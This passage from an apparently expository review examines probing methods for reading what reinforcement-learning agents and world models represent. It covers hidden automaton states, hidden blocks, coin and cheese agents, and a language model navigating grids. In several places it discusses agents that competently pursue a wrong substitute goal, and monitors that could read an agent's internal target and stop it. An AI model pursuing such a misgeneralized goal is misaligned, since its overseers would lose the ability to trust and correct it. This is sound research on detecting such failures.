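The agent chooses the symbol at about half the steps, and the environment draws the rest at random. The agent observes every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain. It never observes the state, so it has to compute the state from the symbols and remember it.

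Since the rules are known, Allchin can calculate the best possible chance of success. If V(q, r) is that chance in state q with r steps left, and δ(q, a) is the state after symbol a, then

V(q, r) = ½ max_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + ½ mean_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

With no steps left, V is 1 at "even" and 0 at "odd". With one step left, an agent that has kept count always succeeds if it controls the step and succeeds half the time if it does not, so V is 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 of the best possible rate.

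Allchin trained recurrent networks with 128 units on this and other automata, and fitted linear probes for the true state on data from the agent's own play (on-policy). He also trained networks of the same kind to predict the state from labelled examples of random play. These reached 100% accuracy, even on episodes four times as long as those in training. So if an agent trained on reward fails to learn the state, the size or design of its network is not the reason.

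### When reward taught the state

The table compares parity (the even-or-odd task) with a task in which the symbols are the binary digits of a number that must end up divisible by three. The state in the second task is the remainder when the number read so far is divided by three. A2C is a simpler learning algorithm than PPO. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

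| Task | Training | Success (1 = best possible) | Random play | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A2C | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.01 |
| Parity | A2C, five times as long | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.02 |
| Parity | PPO | 0.79 | 0.67 | +0.13 |
| Divisible by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 0.48 | +0.02 |
| Divisible by 3 | A2C, five times as long | 0.95 | 0.48 | +0.34 |
| Divisible by 3 | PPO | 0.96 | 0.48 | +0.34 |

An agent can therefore learn the hidden state from reward alone, but whether it does depends on the task, the algorithm and the amount of training. In a longer set of PPO runs, agents learned less of the state as the divisor grew. When the divisor was 11, their probe gap was only 31% as large as that of agents also trained to predict the true state.

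Allchin suggests that parity is hard to learn because a single random symbol makes "even" and "odd" equally likely. Until the agent learns to respond to later symbols, its early choices have no effect on its average reward, so training on reward does little to teach it to keep count. He derives this result for a simplified policy and does not claim that it fully explains the trained agents' behavior.

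He then tested PPO on 153 randomly generated automata. He counted the state as learned if the probe closed at least half of the gap above the majority baseline. By this standard, agents failed to learn the state in 106 automata. In another 21, the state was decodable but the agents' success rate was below 0.85. Agents solved the remaining 26.

Agents failed most often to learn the state in automata where no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. They failed in 86 of 103 such automata, compared with 20 of the other 50. Parity has this property, so the agent can never discard its count and start again.

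Two of the other tasks show why success rates alone cannot explain a failure. In one, the sequence has to end with 1000. The agent achieved only 0.41 of the best possible success rate, although the probe gap was +0.62. In the other, the agent has to produce a valid product-code checksum. It fell 0.82 short of the best possible rate, and the probe gap was only +0.03. The checksum agent apparently had not learned the state. The other agent's network encoded the state, but its policy still chose badly, perhaps because it didn't use the state, or because it used the state but had not learned which symbols to choose.

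High success without a decodable state was rare. Of the 106 automata whose state the agents had not learned, only 2 had a success rate of 0.85 or more. In these tasks, an agent that does well has usually learned the state, but a high score does not guarantee it.

### Editing the decoded state

To test whether policies use the state, Allchin moved the activations along the direction the probe had found and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the correct one for the new state. As a control, he made edits of the same size in a random direction.

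In seven policies that he had also trained to predict the true state, the edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for the random direction. These policies evidently use something close to the decoded state, but he had directly trained them to represent it.

The results were less consistent for agents trained on reward alone. Allchin tested five of them on a task in which the sequence has to end with 101. Edits along the decoded direction worked in 4% to 47% of cases, and random edits worked in 4% to 7%. Three of the five agents responded more to the decoded direction than to a random one. The other two did not, even though the state was highly decodable in this task.

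The state in this task depends only on the last few symbols. A network could remember those symbols and use them directly to choose its next one. A probe could still decode the state, even if the policy never used it in that form.

### States that are easy to predict

On-policy data can also make a state look better represented than it is. Suppose a machine has three states and three symbols, and the symbol R always returns it to the start. An agent picks the symbol on half of the steps and always picks R. The symbols on the other steps are random, and a third of them are R. The machine is therefore at the start after at least two thirds of steps, so a decoder that always guesses the start is right at least that often, even though the agent never needs to know the machine's state.

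At the other steps, R usually occurred only one or two symbols earlier, so a probe can predict the state from a network that remembers just a few symbols. The majority baseline corrects for how often the machine is at the start, but not for how easy it has become to predict the other states.

Allchin therefore also probed the trained networks off-policy, on sequences in which every symbol was random. Ten automata whose states had seemed to be learned no longer met the standard, while four that had failed now met it. For divisibility by five, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the difference came mainly from how often they visited each state.

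Off-policy data also has a drawback, because entirely random sequences differ from those the agent produced during training, and the network may track the state only in familiar sequences. A low off-policy score is therefore good evidence that the network has not learned the automaton's rules in general, but weaker evidence that it was not tracking the state during the agent's own play.

The same problem could affect the Capture the Flag comparison. The main agent played better than the comparison agent, so the two probably encountered different situations. If each probe used data from its own agent's matches, some facts may have been easier to predict for one agent regardless of what its memory contained. Running both networks on the same recorded matches would remove this difference.

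### Networks trained to predict what comes next

Allchin also found that training an agent to predict its observations can help it learn the state, provided the observations contain information about the state. He added an extra symbol to each observation in the divisible-by-five task. When the symbol was pure noise, predicting it did not help, and the agent had a success rate of 0.50 and a probe gap of +0.14. When the symbol identified the true state 10% of the time, the figures rose to 0.90 and +0.38 without prediction training, and to 0.93 and +0.47 with it.

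A world model is a learned simulator that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. Researchers can train a policy inside it, but the simulator does not choose actions or maximize reward. Decoding a fact from a world model therefore does not show that any policy represents that fact.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS divides each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates images by gradually removing noise. These are the r² scores of linear probes in Breakout, from the best layer of each model:

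| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

The paddle is as easy to decode from the pixels as from the trained models, so its high scores are weak evidence of what the models learned. The ball is much easier to decode from the trained models than from the pixels. But the negative scores suggest the baseline probes overfitted, so a more constrained probe on the pixels might have been a fairer comparison.

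These probes do not test memory either, because the ball and paddle are visible. In IRIS, a probe predicted the ball's horizontal position with an r² of 0.83 before the transformer processed the tokens, and the transformer raised the r² by only 0.02. The ball's direction of motion would be a better target, since a single image does not show it.

Zhang also shifted activations in IRIS along the probe directions. The size of the shift correlated with the size of the change in the model's predictions at 0.96 or higher. Zhang concludes that the model uses the decoded information. However, larger shifts would probably change the predictions more in almost any direction, and Zhang reports no control with random directions and measures only how much the predictions changed. A stronger test would be to shift the ball's decoded position to the left and check whether the ball appears further left in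 the predicted image.

### Blocks outside the camera's view

*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) tests another world model, FloWM, on its memory for hidden objects. Six coloured blocks slide around a room and bounce off its walls while a camera moves and turns. FloWM receives 70 frames, then predicts the next 70 from the camera's movements alone.

The agent's memory holds five copies of a 33-by-33-cell map of the floor. One copy stays still, and the other four each shift by one cell per step in a different direction, so they can carry a block's features along while the block is out of view.

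The researchers used two probes to find the exact cell of each block. The linear probe examines each cell separately and has 1,282 weights for each block colour. The convolutional probe examines the whole map and has about 7 million weights. For blocks within the camera's field of view, the linear probe was 95.7% accurate and the convolutional probe was 96.5% accurate. For blocks outside it, accuracy fell to 66.1% for the linear probe and 88.6% for the convolutional probe.

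Since guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time, even the linear probe's result is good evidence that FloWM retains information about hidden blocks. The extra blocks that the larger probe found are harder to interpret, because FloWM may spread information about a block over several cells, or the probe may compute part of the block's position itself.

Accuracy also rose from 89.6% to 94.2% when a block entered the field of view during prediction, although FloWM received no new frames. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this to FloWM writing its own predicted images back into its memory. These images contain no new information about the real room, but writing them back may make the existing information easier to decode.

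FloWM's memory failed when blocks moved in ways that its five copies could not easily follow. In videos with more varied motion, the larger probe found 72.7% of hidden blocks that moved one cell per step along one axis, but only 3.5% of those that moved diagonally. After further training on such videos, new probes still found only 11.0% of the diagonal blocks. An agent that relied on this simulator to fetch a hidden block moving diagonally could go to the wrong place, even if it was pursuing the right block, because the simulator had lost track of the block.

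## From a decoded fact to a claim about the agent's goal

To explain why an agent missed its apparent goal, researchers have to combine several tests, because each one rules out only some of the explanations. They need to answer four questions:

1. Can a probe decode the relevant fact better than the baselines, such as the same probe on the raw observation or on an untrained network?
2. Can it still do so in the episodes where the agent failed?
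3. Does changing the decoded fact inside the network change the agent's moves as predicted?
4. Can the agent reach the object when nothing else competes with it?

The agent's score is weak evidence on the first two questions. In nine of Allchin's tasks, agents fell at least 0.25 short of the best possible success rate, but the probe gap in those tasks ranged from +0.03 to +0.65.

Researchers should measure a probe's accuracy separately on failed episodes. If an agent fails in 10% of episodes, a probe could be right in 90% of all episodes and wrong in every failed one. Researchers should also use activations from before the agent committed to a route.

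It is hard to test whether an agent seeks the cheese when no other goal competes with it. Mini and colleagues excluded mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner never diverge. Success in those mazes would show that the agent can navigate, but not that it seeks the cheese for its own sake. A better test would block the agent's access to the corner but leave the cheese reachable.

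The answers leave different explanations standing:

| Decodable in failed episodes? | Effect of moving the object's decoded position | When nothing competes | Surviving explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Cannot be tested | Any result | The agent did not register the object |
| Yes | None | Any result | The agent probably did not register it, and the decoded fact is a by-product |
| Yes | The agent tries to reach the new position | It tries to reach the object and fails | The agent was unable to act |
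| Yes | Moves towards the new position become more likely | It reaches the object | The agent registered the object, but something overrode it |
| Yes | Moves change, but not towards the new position | It could reach the object but does not | The agent was pursuing something else |

The explanations in the top two rows are the least certain, because the probe may have missed the information or the edit may have been the wrong one. They also don't establish what the agent was pursuing instead. The explanations are easy to confuse. For example, *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a Minecraft agent that misidentified a villager, and calls this goal misgeneralization. By that description, the agent made a recognition error, which belongs in the top row.

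Accurate information does not guarantee that an agent has the intended goal either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but differ sharply elsewhere. It proves that training can then produce an agent that has a correct model of the world but competently pursues the wrong goal. Even perfect answers to the first two questions would not reveal that this agent's goal is wrong.

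To claim that an agent pursues a substitute goal, researchers should also show that it does so competently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their agents still did well on levels where the true and substitute goals require the same moves. On levels where the two goals conflict, they measured how much reward the agents would have earned under the substitute goal. In a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests, they found a substitute goal hard to define, so they counted keys instead. The conflicting levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority.

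### An agent that passes a coin

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers place a coin on a ledge in 1,000 levels of a platform game, and the agent runs past it in 400 of them. They train a linear probe on other levels to pick which of 64 screen cells contains the coin, then apply the probe to the last frame from which the agent could still jump to the ledge.

The probe on the trained network is right in 93% of the levels where the agent takes the coin and 90% of the levels where it goes past the coin. Probes on the pixels and on an untrained network are right about 45% of the time in both groups. The agent therefore probably didn't overlook the coin. If the trained network's probe had dropped to about 45% accuracy in the levels where the agent goes past the coin, the best explanation would have been that the agent overlooked it.

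In the levels where the agent passes the coin, its average probability of jumping at that frame is 0.10. The researchers edit the activations so that the coin decodes as lying on the floor ahead, without changing the image. The probability falls to 0.02, while random edits of the same size leave it between 0.09 and 0.11. The odds of jumping were

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 5.4

times as high with the coin's decoded position on the ledge. The agent registers the coin, and the coin makes it more likely to jump, but it usually runs on anyway.

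Next, the researchers remove the coin and rebuild the levels so that the only way to the end is over the ledge. The agent climbs the ledge in 96 of 100 levels, so it can make the jump. Finally, they put the coin back on the ledge and block the way to the right. The agent takes the coin in 88 of 100 levels, compared with 30 of 100 when the coin is invisible. The remaining explanation is that the agent registered the coin but something overrode the coin's effect on its actions.

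Other results would have changed this conclusion. If the agent had climbed the ledge in only 9 of 100 levels even when it had to, inability would have been a more likely explanation. If it had taken the visible coin no more often than the invisible one, and the edit had only changed how it timed its jumps over nearby obstacles, it would seem to have been pursuing something else.

These tests do not identify what overrode the coin. The agent could be seeking the end wall, or it could have a fixed tendency to run right. To find out, the researchers could put the wall on the left.

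### How the cases compare

In the table below, "implied" means that the observation determines the fact but does not display it.

| Agent | Fact decoded | Visible or hidden | Method | Test of use | Failures examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | Position of the cheese | Visible | Channels found by eye | Patching and edits redirect the agent | Behaviour only |
| CoinRun | Coins, buzzsaws, enemies | Visible | Attribution | Removal of the buzzsaw direction, but not the coin direction | Yes, but inconclusive |
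| Heist | Next object to collect | Implied | Linear probe | Edits redirect the agent, but not along the probe's direction | No |
| Craftax | Next achievement | Mostly implied | Linear probe, no better than the baseline | Edits did not redirect the agent | No |
| Sokoban | Future pushes and moves | Implied | Linear probe per square | Edits change the route | Yes |
| AlphaZero, chess | Threats, material and other concepts | Implied | Sparse linear probe | None for these concepts | No |
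| AlphaZero-style Hex agent | Winning patterns, useless cells | Implied | Linear probe | Behavioural tests only | Partly |
| Leela, chess | Target squares of later moves | Implied | Probe on pairs of squares | Patching and cutting attention | Yes |
| Blind navigator | Collisions, floor plan, past positions | Hidden | Linear and larger probes | Shortened and transplanted memories | Partly |
| Capture the Flag | Flags, teammates, opponents | Partly on screen | Linear probe | None | No |
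| Hidden automaton | State of the automaton | Hidden | Linear probe | Edits, with mixed results | Yes |
| Language model in a grid | Contents of each cell | Visible | Probe with a hidden layer | Patching worked only across all layers | Yes |

The clearest tests of whether an agent uses a decoded fact come from networks that store the fact at a matching place on a board or map, because researchers can predict what an edit at that place should do. Networks that carry hidden facts tend to spread them over a whole recurrent state, which makes a precise edit harder. In studies of Sokoban agents and the Leela network, researchers decoded the relevant facts while the agent was failing, but few people would doubt what those agents were trying to do. The goals of the maze and CoinRun agents are in dispute, and no published study appears to report how accurately a probe locates the cheese or coin when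 the agent ignores it.

### Internal target information

Researchers could also try to decode an agent's target from its activations, instead of facts about the environment. Paul Colognese argues that an agent can reliably bring about an outcome only if something inside it distinguishes actions that lead to that outcome from actions that don't. He calls this internal target information. The agent needs it to choose its actions, so it must exist before the agent reaches the target. Someone monitoring the network might therefore be able to read the target in advance and stop the agent if the target was harmful.

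A thermostat is the simplest example. Suppose it should keep a room at T* = 20 °C. A small network can do this with two units that respond to the current temperature T:

h₁ = max(0, T* − T) and h₂ = max(0, T − T*)

The thermostat turns on the radiator if h₁ is at least as large as h₂, and the air conditioning otherwise. At 17 °C, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so the radiator turns on. Changing T* to 22 would make the room two degrees warmer.

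The target here is a fixed number in the network's weights, so an ordinary probe trained on this thermostat would be useless. It could score 100% by always answering "20". Researchers would have to compare thermostats with different targets or inspect the weights, but inspecting the weights can also mislead. Doubling all the weights into the two units and halving those out of them would change the stored number to 40 without changing how the thermostat behaves.

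In Colognese's maze example, an agent has to reach a yellow star in a maze that also contains a red gem. It simulates where each plan would take it and scores the final position m by its distance from the star s:

V = −(|m_x − s_x| + |m_y − s_y|)

A plan that ends four squares to the right of the star and two above it scores −6. A plan that ends on the star scores 0, the maximum, so the agent chooses that one. A probe could decode the star's position, which varies from maze to maze, but the gem's position may be just as easy to decode. The scoring rule makes the star the target, so to identify the target from the network, researchers would have to find the part that implements this rule and work out which positions it scores highest.

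An object's position is useful for any goal that involves the object. Without the minus sign in the formula, the agent would get as far from the star as it could, but the activations that feed into the scoring rule would be unchanged for a given maze. A probe on them would locate the star equally well with or without the minus sign. An agent that used the star only as a landmark could also have the same activations.

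Researchers developing the idea tested it with probes on Procgen maze networks. The cheese was easier to decode from the middle and later layers of a network trained to find cheese than from the same layers of an untrained network or one trained to go to the top right corner. In mazes that also contained a red gem, the cheese network's later layers encoded the cheese's position but little about the gem's. The researchers predicted from this that the agent would go to the cheese, and it did.

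The prediction relied on a short list of candidate targets. It also assumed that the agent would approach whatever it tracked, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it. They also could not identify the corner as a target, because all the networks encoded its position.

If researchers edit the activations to move the cheese's decoded position to the left and the agent goes left, they can rule out that it is avoiding the cheese. But the edit changes a position, and the rule that makes the agent approach that position may be elsewhere in the network. The dispute over channel 55 in the maze agent was partly about the difference between encoding a position and encoding the rule for approaching it. To show that they had found the information that determines the agent's target, researchers would have to change which object the agent pursues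 without changing the decoded position of any object.

### Scoring moves against the agent's own map

An agent may also pursue the right target but fail because its internal map of the environment is wrong. Arghal and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens by scoring every move against both the true map and a map decoded from the agent's activations. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, receives the whole grid as text and reasons in words before choosing each move.

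Their probe has a hidden layer of 1,024 units. It predicts whether a cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor from the cell's coordinates and the activations recorded just before the model starts to reason. It was right for about 70% of cells, while a linear probe stayed below 40%. The researchers took the most probable cells for the agent and the goal, then calculated the best moves on the resulting map.

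| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%, ranging from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can account for a substantial fraction of the failures.

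That conclusion depends on the decoded map being the agent's own map, and some of the decoded map's errors clearly come from the probe or from how the researchers read it. In grids without walls, all of the agent's moves were optimal on the true map but only 94.6% were optimal on the decoded one, so the agent cannot have been relying on the decoded map when the two disagreed.

The researchers also report that, of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were correct on the true map for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest. Together with the table, this implies that out of 1,000 moves on the smallest grids, about 13 were right only on the decoded map and about 86 only on the true map. On the largest grids, both numbers were about 130. The decoded map therefore accounts for many wrong moves, but it makes at least as many correct moves look wrong.

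A map with random errors would also explain some of the agent's wrong moves. Suppose the goal is five cells directly above the agent, so that only "up" is optimal. If the probe places the goal one cell too far right, "right" is also optimal on the decoded map. An agent that moved right for an unrelated reason would then seem to have acted sensibly on a false belief. Such errors were common. The chart on Arghal and colleagues' poster appears to show the probe finding the exact goal cell in 80% of the smallest grids but only 20% of the largest.

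One control would be to shift the agent and the goal on the true map by random errors as large as the probe's. If the decoded map explained many more wrong moves than the shifted maps did, its errors would probably reflect the agent's own errors. Arghal and colleagues do not report this comparison. They show that the agent's moves fit better when they allow up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the agent plans under uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

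The evidence that the agent uses the decoded map is weak. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching one layer changed none of the 456 moves tested, while patching all layers at once always changed the move. Copying so many activations does little to identify which information mattered. Timing is also a problem, because the model can consult the grid again while it reasons and may correct an error in its earlier map before it moves.

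A wrong move can also come from a competing target. In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The map probe has no label for keys, so researchers who scored these runs against its maps could wrongly conclude that the agent made some of those moves because it was mistaken about where the goal was.
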